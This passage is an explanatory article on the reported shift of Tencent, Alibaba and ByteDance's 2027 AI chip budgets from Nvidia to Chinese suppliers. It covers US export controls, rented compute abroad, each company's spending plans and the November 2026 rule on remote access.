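# Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance's reported shift of 2027 AI chip spending from Nvidia to Chinese suppliers

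## How Chinese technology companies obtained Nvidia computing before November 2026

On 2 December 2026 Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were shifting to Chinese suppliers part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and rented Nvidia computing. The report cited four unnamed people and came two weeks after a US rule restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. AsiaOne also ran the story, as *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026).

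Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that run advanced AI. The US government has barred it from selling its best chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies have kept using large amounts of Nvidia hardware. They bought the weaker chips that the US allowed and rented the stronger ones in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia.

### The companies and the chips

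Tencent owns WeChat, China's dominant messaging and payments app, and one of the world's largest games businesses. Alibaba runs online marketplaces and a cloud business, and develops the Qwen family of AI models. ByteDance owns TikTok, its Chinese counterpart Douyin, and the chatbot Doubao. All three use AI chips to build their own models, run them inside their apps, and choose the videos, products and advertisements each user sees. Alibaba also uses them to rent computing to other firms. Its revenue from AI cloud and compute services rose 53% in a year, to nearly 61 billion yuan ($9 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

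The chips are AI accelerators, processors designed for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. An accelerator does many thousands of these multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. Nvidia's accelerators grew out of graphics processing units (GPUs), and people in the industry still call them GPUs. Developers program them through CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. China Money Network's *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) gives CUDA as one reason Nvidia chips stayed popular in China after Huawei and others released alternatives.

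Companies use accelerators to train AI models and to run them. Training, which creates or improves a model, usually takes thousands of accelerators working on a single task, with fast links between them. Inference, which runs the finished model to answer users, can take as much computing in total, but small groups of chips can do it separately. A company can therefore train a model in one country and serve it from another, as many Chinese companies came to do.

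Nvidia designs its chips and relies chiefly on TSMC of Taiwan to make them. TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. Foundries group their technology into generations called process nodes, each labelled with a size in nanometres; a smaller number means a denser and more efficient chip. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside it and feed it data quickly, and advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory into one fast unit. Chinese designers such as Huawei need foundries, HBM and advanced packaging too.

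### Buying from Nvidia

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* recounts that Chinese companies could legally buy the A100, Nvidia's 2020 accelerator, until October 2022. That month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, set performance limits on the chips that companies could sell to China without a licence, and the A100 exceeded them.

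Nvidia responded with weaker chips for the Chinese market. The H800 was a version of the H100, then Nvidia's best chip, with slower connections to other chips. When BIS tightened the limits in October 2023 to cover the H800, Nvidia designed the H20, which had far less processing power. Chinese companies still bought these chips in bulk. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* estimates that China legally received roughly one million Nvidia GPUs in 2024, most of them H800s and H20s, and lists ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent among the customers. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips that year.

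In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20 as well. CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* objected that Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with the earlier rules, and that such restrictions might gain time but were not a strategy. In July the administration let Nvidia apply to sell the H20 again.

By then Chinese authorities were also an obstacle, urging the country's technology companies not to use the H20, as Gao reported in *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia’s advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers* (2026). The government wants a chip industry that can do without American suppliers, and H20 purchases by companies such as Tencent could take sales from Huawei.

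In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, in return for a quarter of the revenue. BIS implemented the licensing part of this in a rule of 15 January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). Under its earlier presumption of denial, BIS would refuse a licence for such a chip unless there was a special reason to grant one. Under the new rule, it would judge each application to export H200-class chips from the United States to China on its merits.

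A chip qualified under the rule if its total processing performance (TPP) was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on, so a chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualified, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips did not.

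To get a licence, the exporter had to certify that the sale would not delay American customers' orders or divert foundry capacity from them. Total shipments of the product to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the company had shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test each shipment, and the Chinese buyer had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely. BIS could still refuse a licence if these conditions were met, and the licences it granted reportedly limited each customer to 75,000 chips, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026).

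In the January rule, BIS kept the presumption of denial for companies headquartered in China that wanted the chips outside the country. Alibaba, for example, could apply to install H200s in Hangzhou but had little prospect of a licence to own them in Malaysia. To use advanced Nvidia chips there, the practical option was to rent them from a non-Chinese owner.

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent also bought Nvidia workstation chips, which are not sold as data-centre accelerators. According to China Money Network, they acquired the RTX Pro 6000D and RTX Pro 5000 for simpler AI work. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million units of the next model, the RTX Pro 5500, for delivery after 2026, while Chinese regulators questioned whether the companies needed them. Such large orders for a compromise product suggest that these companies were short of computing.

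Direct sales of the better chips stopped in November 2026. ABC News reported on 19 November that Nvidia said it was "no longer shipping" chips including the H200, even though the Trump administration had approved some sales. Nvidia made the statement after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned. He has since returned, so the company may change its position. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) argues that the old arrangements are unlikely to return with him, because Washington has since changed its policy and Nvidia's suppliers and investors are withdrawing from anything connected with China.

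### Renting Nvidia chips abroad

An AI developer can train a model on chips it does not own by renting time on a cluster in someone else's data centre, sending its data and code there over a network, and downloading the finished model. For Chinese companies, this remote access had two advantages over buying chips. The rented chips could be better, since a data centre in Malaysia could install the Blackwell generation that Nvidia was not allowed to sell to Chinese customers. There was also no cap on how much computing a customer could use through the cloud, as King points out, whereas H200 purchases had a reported ceiling of 75,000.

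Most of this was lawful because the US Export Administration Regulations mainly govern goods that cross borders. If a Malaysian operator bought its Nvidia chips legally and kept them in Malaysia, a Chinese customer could use them remotely without any chip entering China. *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article by the Chinese magazine Caijing on the financial site Wallstreetcn, set out the exceptions. A company on a US entity or sanctions list could not rent controlled capacity without a licence. Hiding a Chinese owner behind a foreign shell company, giving the provider false papers, or shipping the chips on to China was an offence.

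BIS could have restricted the practice earlier by attaching conditions to its export licences that controlled what foreign data centres did with American chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that BIS had this authority but had not historically used it, probably because officials did not yet see remote access as an imminent threat to national security. Chinese companies could in principle also rent computing in the United States. Carnegie thought they probably did, but that most preferred third countries, where the US government finds it harder to collect intelligence on them.

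Caijing's sources in the data-centre business summed up the resulting division of labour as "train abroad, infer at home". Companies did the heavy work of training in Southeast Asia and the lighter work of answering users in China. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models primarily on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. China Money Network reported that Tencent signed a deal to lease 100,000 GPUs in the region from the American company Oracle. The lease covered more chips than Tencent could have bought under the reported H200 ceiling.

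Data centres expanded to meet demand, only part of which came from Chinese tenants. In Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore, contracted capacity rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts, according to figures from the research firm Structure Research reproduced by 华尔街见闻. The same article cites Nvidia's accounts, in which the share of revenue billed to Singapore rose from 15% to about 22%. This is weaker evidence because a billing address shows who paid for the chips but not where they went, as Nvidia has insisted, let alone who uses them.

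On 12 January 2026 the US House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote use of a chip as it controls exports. The bill then went to the Senate. In July the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models on many tests, and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of training it on an Nvidia cluster in Thailand. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by August BIS was mapping how Chinese firms legally rented Nvidia chips overseas. The November rule followed three months later.

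The amount of computing that Chinese companies rent is hard to determine because there is no public record of it. The most useful estimate comes from an October 2026 study by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP added up the computing power of chips made in China, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign cloud capacity. It expressed the total in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports that IFP projected China's total would rise from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, and the part it reached by remote access from 1 million to 2.8 million.

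The share quoted in news reports, roughly one-third, is for the end of 2027, when IFP expected data centres abroad to provide 2.8 million of China's 8.8 million H100-equivalents. The share for 2026 is lower. *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal's account of the study, gives about 24%, while the rounded totals give 22%. IFP expected China to add 4.2 million H100-equivalents in 2027, including 1.8 million (43%) from data centres abroad. A company planning its 2027 budget in the autumn of 2026 would have been counting on that growth.

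The 2027 figures are a projection that assumes the trends from before the November rule would have continued. The base is uncertain too. ChinaTalk separately estimated that China had access to about an eighth of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents of AI computing, or roughly 2.5 million. IFP's figure for 2026 is nearly twice that, at 4.6 million. Some of the gap may be due to the estimates covering different dates, since China has been adding chips quickly, but some of it probably reflects how little anyone can observe directly. IFP also used its study to call for tighter limits on foreign cloud access, so it had no motive to understate the problem. In both estimates, remote access was among the largest parts of China's total.

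Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggling supplied another 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents up to the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000.

### The turn to Chinese chips before the rule

Chinese companies had begun to replace Nvidia well before November 2026, partly because their government told them to. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had instructed state-funded data-centre projects to use only Chinese AI chips. According to Gao, a national plan to spend roughly 2 trillion yuan ($294 billion) on data centres over five years reserves at least 80% of core technologies, including chips, for domestic companies. Neither measure directly binds Tencent, Alibaba or ByteDance when they build with their own money, but both give Huawei and its rivals a large protected market and revenue to improve their products.

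The three companies were also developing or looking for alternatives. Cao's *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip* (June 2026) described China's technology groups turning from general-purpose GPUs to custom chips, which are designed for a narrower set of tasks. In September Alibaba presented its own, the Zhenwu V900, which its chief executive called the most powerful AI chip in China. ByteDance was in talks to buy inference chips from Iluvatar CoreX, a Chinese designer, and was testing processors from Baidu's chip unit Kunlunxin, according to a Reuters report cited in TrendForce's *Chinese Firms Reportedly Raise Domestic AI Chip Budget Share*. Chinese companies were already keeping inference work in China.

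In July 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial data company, published a survey of 60 executives at Chinese software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies. Their companies were spending 30% of their accelerator budgets on domestic products and expected to spend 46% over the next 12 months. Gao, who reported the results, notes that 80% of the executives were over budget on infrastructure that year, mostly because of the cost of AI projects.

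If Chinese suppliers' share rises from 30% to 46%, the effect on Nvidia and other foreign suppliers will depend on total spending. If budgets stayed level, spending on foreign accelerators would fall 23%, from 70 to 54 of every 100 yuan. If budgets grew by 30%, foreign suppliers would sell about as much as before, and the growth would go to Chinese suppliers. The second case is plausible because four in five executives are already overspending.

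The sample is also a poor guide to Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. It had only sixty respondents, mostly from industries that use AI, where few companies train a frontier model. A bank that runs a customer-service chatbot can change its chips more easily than a company in the middle of a training run on thousands of them. The survey does show that these executives were planning to buy more Chinese chips four months before the November rule existed.

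Market shares appear to show a much faster change. TrendForce cited the Korean outlet eToday, which attributed to the investment bank Bernstein a forecast that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market would fall from about 40% in 2025 to around 8% in 2026, while Huawei's would pass 50%. Because these figures were relayed through two outlets, they are a rough indication at best. Huawei has claimed that its Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews.

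Even if both are right, they are consistent with IFP's finding that about 65% of the computing available to China in 2027 would run on American-designed chips. Market share measures what suppliers sell in China in a given year, so it leaves out the chips that Chinese companies bought earlier and still use, and those they rent in Johor. A company could buy only Huawei chips for its data centres in China in 2026 and still train its best model on Nvidia chips.

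## What was reported on 2 December 2026, and what each company plans

Not all of Reuters's four sources commented on every point in its story. The only budget figure, Tencent's planned 30 billion yuan, comes from one person.

### What the sources told Reuters

The table lists the main claims in the Reuters text, which AsiaOne carried, with the number of people behind each.

| Claim | Status | People |
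|---|---|---|
| The three companies are redirecting part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers | Under way | Four |
| Tencent may move as much as half of its Nvidia budget | Under consideration | Two |
| Tencent would move most of that budget if it lost access to Nvidia chips altogether | Conditional | Two |
| Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 | Original plan | One |
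| Tencent may spend more with Enflame | Possible | Two |
| Huawei will remain Tencent's largest Chinese chip supplier | Expected | One |
| Alibaba will spend more on its chip unit, T-Head | Planned | Two |
| ByteDance will spend more on its own chips and keep buying from Huawei and Cambricon | Planned | Two |
| Total AI investment by Chinese cloud providers will slow | Expected | Three |
| Tencent's total spending will fall in 2027 | Expected | One |
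| How much money each company will move | Undecided | Number not given |

The companies have not settled the amounts because they are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the November rule on remote access. Reuters could therefore report the direction of the change but not its size. The News International's *China's tech giants rewrite AI chip strategy as US restrictions mount* (2026) was less careful. It said the companies would probably put Chinese chips first "instead of choosing Nvidia's", which Reuters's sources did not say. Even if Tencent moved the full half it is considering, it would still spend the other half on Nvidia hardware.

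Nvidia declined to comment, and Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei, Enflame and Cambricon did not respond to Reuters. Reuters described its sources only as people familiar with the matter, so readers cannot tell whether they work for the buyers, the suppliers or someone else. The general shift toward Chinese chips is better supported, because executives at Tencent and Alibaba told investors in November that they would rely more on them. ByteDance is private and holds no earnings calls, so outsiders know its budget only through unnamed sources.

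Much of the Nvidia money was probably meant for use abroad. Feng reported in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (2026) that in May Beijing had still not let local companies import the H200. Nvidia has since stopped shipping it. The companies therefore had few ways to spend a large Nvidia budget in China when the November rule came.

### Tencent

Tencent could move more or less than 15 billion yuan to Chinese suppliers, which is half of the 30 billion it plans to spend. The 30 billion is a minimum and covers Nvidia chips, while the proposal to move up to half applies to a broader budget that also includes rented chips and related hardware. Tencent's lease of 100,000 GPUs from Oracle would count as renting. If the broader budget were 50 billion yuan, half would be 25 billion. But half is the most Tencent is considering, and if it moved a fifth of 30 billion, Chinese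 suppliers would get 6 billion.

Thirty billion yuan is about $4.5 billion, and 15 billion yuan is about $2.3 billion. The News International converted the 30 billion yuan to $4.2 billion, which implies a rate of 7.1 yuan to the dollar, but by November the rate was closer to 6.65. An Associated Press story that ABC News ran used about that rate to convert 50.5 billion yuan to $7.6 billion.

These sums are small beside Tencent's capital expenditure, its spending on long-lived assets such as servers and buildings. According to Tencent's results announcement of 18 November, the company spent 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, more than six times the 13 billion of a year earlier. It spent 166.2 billion over the first nine months, so 15 billion would be about 9% of that. A shift of this size could greatly change a small chip designer's business while having little effect on Tencent's.

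Capital expenditure also leaves out some of what Tencent pays for computing. Its free cash flow, the cash left after operating costs and investment, was minus 69.1 billion yuan in the third quarter. Eastmoney's *资本开支814亿、同比增527%* (2026) reports that it would have been plus 16.9 billion without advance payments for computing, so those payments must have come to about 86 billion yuan. Tencent counted them in its operating cash flow, separately from the 65.1 billion it paid for capital expenditure.

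Compared with these outlays, 30 billion yuan for a year of Nvidia chips looks surprisingly low. Nvidia may already be a minor supplier to Tencent, or the figure may leave out most of the computing that Tencent rents. Reuters did not give enough detail to tell which is true. If the figure does leave out that computing, the November rule affects much more of Tencent's spending than 30 billion yuan.

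One source expected Tencent's overall spending to fall in 2027. But two weeks earlier, Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, told investors that cash capital expenditure had peaked and might fluctuate around that level through 2027, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent's Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*. He also expected advance payments to decline because Tencent had secured long-term contracts. Both accounts could be right if capital expenditure stays level while advance payments shrink. If they conflict, Mitchell's statement deserves more weight because he is a named executive who was speaking to shareholders, although Tencent may have since revised its plans.

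Tencent also has a financial reason to postpone any purchase that can wait. Its president, Martin Lau, expected equipment prices to stay high in 2027 and fall substantially in 2028, Yicai Global reported.

Huawei was Tencent's largest Chinese chip supplier in 2026, and one source expected this to continue. Huawei also competes with Tencent in cloud computing. Enflame, a chip designer in which Tencent has invested, may get more of Tencent's chip spending. Orders from Tencent would help pay for Enflame's next chips, could raise the value of Tencent's investment, and would make Tencent less dependent on Huawei.

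Tencent may also buy from Baidu's Kunlunxin, which Reuters did not name as a supplier. Huxiu's *阿里腾讯百度齐交底，国产AI芯片不藏了* (2026) mentions market talk that Tencent had become a large Kunlunxin customer.

### Alibaba

Reuters gave no figure for Alibaba's Nvidia budget, but its sources said Alibaba planned to spend more than Tencent overseas on Nvidia chips and related hardware. This does not necessarily mean Alibaba planned to spend more than 30 billion yuan. That figure is for Tencent's Nvidia chips, with no location specified, while the comparison may cover only overseas spending.

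Alibaba's capital expenditure was 50.5 billion yuan from July to September 2026, up 60% from a year earlier, according to ABC News. Four quarters at that pace would total about 200 billion yuan.

Alibaba owns T-Head, the unit that designs its Zhenwu chips, so it pays for their design and manufacturing but keeps the profit within the group. A company that buys chips from Huawei also pays for Huawei's profit. According to Yicai Global's *China's Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power*, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors on 19 November that the margins of its cloud and AI businesses would probably improve significantly by 2028, compared with when it relied mainly on outside chips.

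Alibaba may soon share some of T-Head's profit with outside shareholders. T-Head has filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, and Huxiu cites market reports that it will list in Hong Kong in 2027 and raise at least $2 billion to $3 billion. That would be less than half of what Alibaba spent on capital projects in one quarter, so T-Head will probably still depend on Alibaba's money and orders.

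Wu went further in public than Reuters's sources did, saying that T-Head would provide the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips. Alibaba would reserve the best of them mainly for developing its own models, and buy other Chinese companies' chips for inference. Accounts differ on when this would happen. Huxiu gives 2027 and 2028, while Yicai Global and Caixin's *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期* (2026) put it after 2027.

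The date matters because Reuters was describing the budget for 2027. If Huxiu is right, Alibaba has already told investors that most of its new chips in 2027 will be its own, which is a bigger change than redirecting "part" of a budget. If the change comes after 2027, Alibaba will still need many chips from elsewhere in 2027. T-Head plans to start mass production of its next chip, the V900, in the first quarter of 2027, and Alibaba expects to put large clusters of them into commercial use in the second. Even on schedule, the V900 can contribute little in the early months of the year. Wu was also talking about new chips, which may not include the computing that Alibaba rents.

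Alibaba may also build less than it had planned. In September it set a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity worldwide by 2032 (Zhang, *Alibaba targets 20 GW of global data-center capacity by 2032*, 2026). Data-centre capacity is measured in electrical power because power limits how many chips a site can run. TMTPost's *吴泳铭首先要给20GW“找工作”* cites forecasts from Goldman Sachs and others that put Alibaba Cloud at about 4 to 6 gigawatts. The target therefore meant growing to three to five times the current size in six years.

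Wu told investors in November that Alibaba might lower the target and somewhat reduce capital expenditure because computing policies had changed greatly in different parts of the world. He did not give a new target. According to TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*, he also said Alibaba would invest more actively in Chinese computing and its supply chain.

Alibaba will probably keep spending heavily through 2027 and make most of any cuts later, despite the lower target for 2032. TMTPost reported that Wu described 2027 and the first half of 2028 as Alibaba's largest period of sustained investment. Yicai Global, reporting the same call, wrote that Alibaba was moving past its period of heaviest investment. TMTPost's version fits better with other reports of Alibaba's plans. Caixin reported that Alibaba would invest heavily in expanding production, and Huxiu reported that free cash flow would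 turn positive only in the second half of 2028.

### ByteDance

A preliminary ByteDance plan from late 2025 proposed 160 billion yuan of capital expenditure for 2026. Two people told Feng in May that the company had raised this to more than 200 billion yuan ($30 billion). One of them said rising memory-chip prices caused part of the increase, so ByteDance's computing capacity will grow by less than its budget.

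ByteDance can probably afford this. The Information's *ByteDance's First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* reports, citing three people, that net profit fell by a single-digit percentage in the first half of 2026 while revenue rose about 30%. At $20 billion in six months, ByteDance was earning more than it planned to invest. The supply of suitable chips is more likely than a lack of money to limit what it buys in 2027.

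Reuters's sources didn't say how large ByteDance's Nvidia budget was or how much of it the company would redirect. Some of the change had started before the November rule. Feng reported in May that ByteDance had already given Chinese AI chips a proportionally larger budget, to reduce geopolitical risk and to follow Beijing's call to use more of them. Nobody outside the company can say how much the rule added to the shift without knowing how much ByteDance had already planned to move.

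ByteDance will continue to buy from Huawei and from Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI chips. Reuters called both long-standing suppliers and mentioned no ownership tie. Smaller designers could also benefit. In June, analysts thought that Iluvatar CoreX was the best placed of the second-tier companies to win ByteDance's business, according to Liu (2026), in *Which Chinese chipmakers will win a share of ByteDance's AI billions?*

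ByteDance also designs AI chips for its own services, such as its Doubao models and its video generator, Seedance. In mid-2026 it planned to produce at least 100,000 inference chips that year and possibly 350,000 later, under a project code-named SeedChip, as 鲍 reported in *字节跳动亮出算力底牌，自研CPU定档2027年量产*. It was also developing a server CPU, a general-purpose processor, for mass production in the second half of 2027. That chip would mainly replace Intel and AMD processors, so spending on it would not directly replace spending on Nvidia's accelerators.

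A more ambitious estimate, credited to the Chinese newspaper 21st Century Business Herald, is that ByteDance's own chips will meet nearly half of its demand in 2027. This estimate does not appear in the Reuters text. SeedChip's production plans do not confirm it, because the share of demand met also depends on the chips' performance and ByteDance's total needs. The estimate would be more plausible if "demand" meant inference alone, since SeedChip is an inference chip and ByteDance would still need other accelerators to train its models.

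### Why a larger Chinese share can go with a smaller total

Three of Reuters's sources expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow, even as the companies moved money to Chinese suppliers. Both can happen because a company can cancel Nvidia spending faster than it can find replacements. The sources also said that Chinese chip production could not keep pace with demand.

Suppose a company planned to spend 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips and 20 billion on Chinese ones. It then cuts its Nvidia spending by 15 billion, but Chinese suppliers can deliver only 5 billion yuan's worth of extra chips. The company now spends 15 billion on Nvidia chips and 25 billion on Chinese ones. The Chinese share rises from 40% to 62.5%, while its total chip spending falls from 50 billion to 40 billion.

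Lower prices could also reduce the total. Huxiu puts the cost of Chinese inference chips 30% to 60% below Nvidia's. If a Chinese chip does the same job for 40% less, replacing 15 billion yuan of Nvidia hardware costs 9 billion yuan. The company then spends less without losing computing power, unlike the company in the earlier example, which has to manage with fewer chips. If Tencent's spending falls in 2027, the total alone would not show whether the cause was lower prices or fewer chips.

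## What the US rule of November 2026 changed

Until November 2026, most Chinese companies could rent as much Nvidia computing abroad as they could find and afford. BIS now requires a licence to supply advanced chips to foreign data centres that provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing. It also requires a licence to ship such chips to Malaysia and four other countries, and the same rule will make it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign foundries. The rule affects both the Nvidia computing that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance rent and some of the chips they could buy or design instead.

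### How the rule came about

For years, BIS did not regard renting out computing power as an export. It concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that its regulations did not cover providing computing through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley Rein recounts this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) and finds that the new rule narrows the old position without entirely overturning it. BIS controls the supply of chips to a data centre, and whether the supplier needs a licence depends on whom the data centre serves.

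The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the text on 16 November as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS, which still has to process the licence applications, did not explain the arrangement.

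According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), chip smuggling to China was drawing worldwide attention, and observers expected Congress to scrutinize the administration's handling of it. Stan reported that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before the rule came out, after acknowledging an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. He returned to the post later that month.

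### When a supplier needs a licence

The main provision applies to anyone who exports advanced AI chips from the United States, ships them between foreign countries, or transfers them within one. They need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. TPP is the measure of processing power that BIS used in its January rule on the H200, and the aggregate is the total for all the chips involved.

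The text refers to "super intelligence" or "SI" chips because an executive order requires agencies to use those words for artificial intelligence. They are the same AI chips that BIS has controlled since 2022. The provision also covers servers that contain the chips, and related software and technology. BIS often exempts foreign-made products if American parts make up a small enough share of their value, but it does not allow that exemption here. The provision therefore covers a server assembled in Taiwan even if the Nvidia chips inside account for very little of its value.

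The provision can apply to a data centre in any foreign country. Data centres in the United States appear to fall outside it, because a sale of chips between two American companies within the country is not an export, so the rule does not seem to stop Chinese companies from renting computing there.

The rule covers companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include mainland China and Hong Kong. It also covers any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. ByteDance's subsidiary in Singapore is therefore covered, even though it is a Singaporean company. The provision applies to indirect as well as direct access, so companies cannot avoid it by renting through an intermediary. If a Malaysian reseller rented chips in its own name and Tencent used them, the data centre would still be supplying Tencent.

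US export regulations define "knowledge" more broadly than everyday usage does. It includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company has deliberately avoided finding out. If Nvidia sells chips to a new Malaysian operator with one large customer, and everything about the project suggests that customer is ByteDance, Nvidia could need a licence even if nobody has told it the customer's name. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also requires chip exporters, data centres and foreign foundries to investigate their customers, including any Chinese ownership or control.

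If the use of imported chips changes, the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer has to get a licence. This would apply, for example, if a data centre imported chips for European customers and rented them to Alibaba a year later. Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement covers even someone who had no part in the original sale. Without it, operators could have imported chips freely and signed up Chinese customers afterwards.

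BIS will decide applications case by case. This is more lenient than the presumption of denial that BIS kept in January for Chinese companies that want to own chips abroad, but in practice the difference may be small. BIS wrote that the restrictions would "undermine" the ability of these companies to train advanced models on American chips, so it will probably be reluctant to approve large training clusters, though it won't be clear how reluctant until it starts deciding applications.

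### How much computing the limit allows

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 990 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 H100s reach the limit of 12,000,000. Based on Nvidia's published speeds, it takes fewer of its newer chips to reach the limit.

| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP | Chips at the limit | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 5,000 | 2,400 | 300 servers of 8 chips |
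| H100 (2022) | 15,800 | 760 | 95 servers of 8 chips |
| Blackwell, in the GB200 NVL72 | 40,000 | 300 | Just over 4 racks of 72 chips |
| Blackwell Ultra, in the GB300 NVL72 | 60,000 | 200 | Just under 3 racks of 72 chips |

For a chip that can work with numbers of several lengths, BIS uses the length that gives the highest TPP. The Blackwell chip in a GB200 rack performs about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 40,000. Blackwell Ultra, the chip in GB300 racks, scores highest with 4-bit numbers, where 15,000 trillion operations per second give a TPP of 60,000. An operator could rent a Chinese company four full GB200 racks, or 11.5 million TPP, without a licence, but a fifth would exceed the limit. A third GB300 rack would also exceed it.

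BIS set a fixed limit on computing power, so the number of chips allowed will keep falling as chips improve. Meanwhile, the leading American companies will use more and more computing power.

A company can still run experiments, train smaller models and adapt existing ones below the limit. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same processing speed as H100s. With 760 such chips, the same run would take about five months. V3 was among the best freely downloadable models when it came out, but matching the best models of 2026 would take far more computing.

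The rule leaves very little room for the kind of contract the three companies had been signing. If the 100,000 GPUs in Tencent's reported lease from Oracle were all H100s, they would total about 1.6 billion TPP, more than 130 times the limit. If they were Blackwell chips, the total would be more than 330 times the limit.

Tencent could not easily avoid the limit by splitting the lease among many sites. BIS adds together the computing in linked data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Large cloud companies normally run their data centres in much this way, so they may have to count several sites as one. To rent 100,000 H100s within the limit, Tencent would need more than 130 unlinked sites.

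Even if Tencent found that many sites, it could not use them as one training cluster. Unconnected data centres could help a Chinese company run inference for users abroad, but would not help it train its largest models.

Smaller companies face a different problem if BIS counts all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. Suppose three start-ups each rent 300 H100s from the same operator. Each is below the limit, but their combined 900 chips exceed it. BIS's introduction to the rule leaves the counting method unclear, because it refers in some places to computing for "companies" and in others to computing for "an entity". Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing for Chinese customers from the rest, which treats those customers as a group. The firm also expects the threshold and the counting method to be key subjects of public comment. Tencent, Alibaba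 and ByteDance have less at stake, because each needs far more than 760 H100s by itself.

### The exception for recommendation systems

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each person sees. It reasoned that this software does not pose the same threat to national security as other advanced AI.

The exception could be valuable to all three companies, which use AI chips for this work. If ByteDance runs TikTok's recommendations on Nvidia chips in a rented data centre in Europe, the operator should not need a licence for that work, however many chips it takes.

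Chatbots and general-purpose language models do not qualify just because the company using them also runs a shop or a video app. If ByteDance rented a cluster for TikTok and then used it to train Doubao, the operator would need a licence for the new use. The operator may find this hard to police, because the same accelerators can do both jobs and a cloud company often cannot see what programs its customers run. Recommendation systems have also started to use techniques from language models, so it may be hard to tell permitted work from restricted work.

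The three companies do not publish what share of their rented computing goes to recommendations rather than other AI, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it the exception protects. The exception probably covers little of the most advanced training that the Carnegie Endowment associated with Alibaba and ByteDance in Southeast Asia, because that training produced language models and other general AI.

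### Malaysia and four other countries

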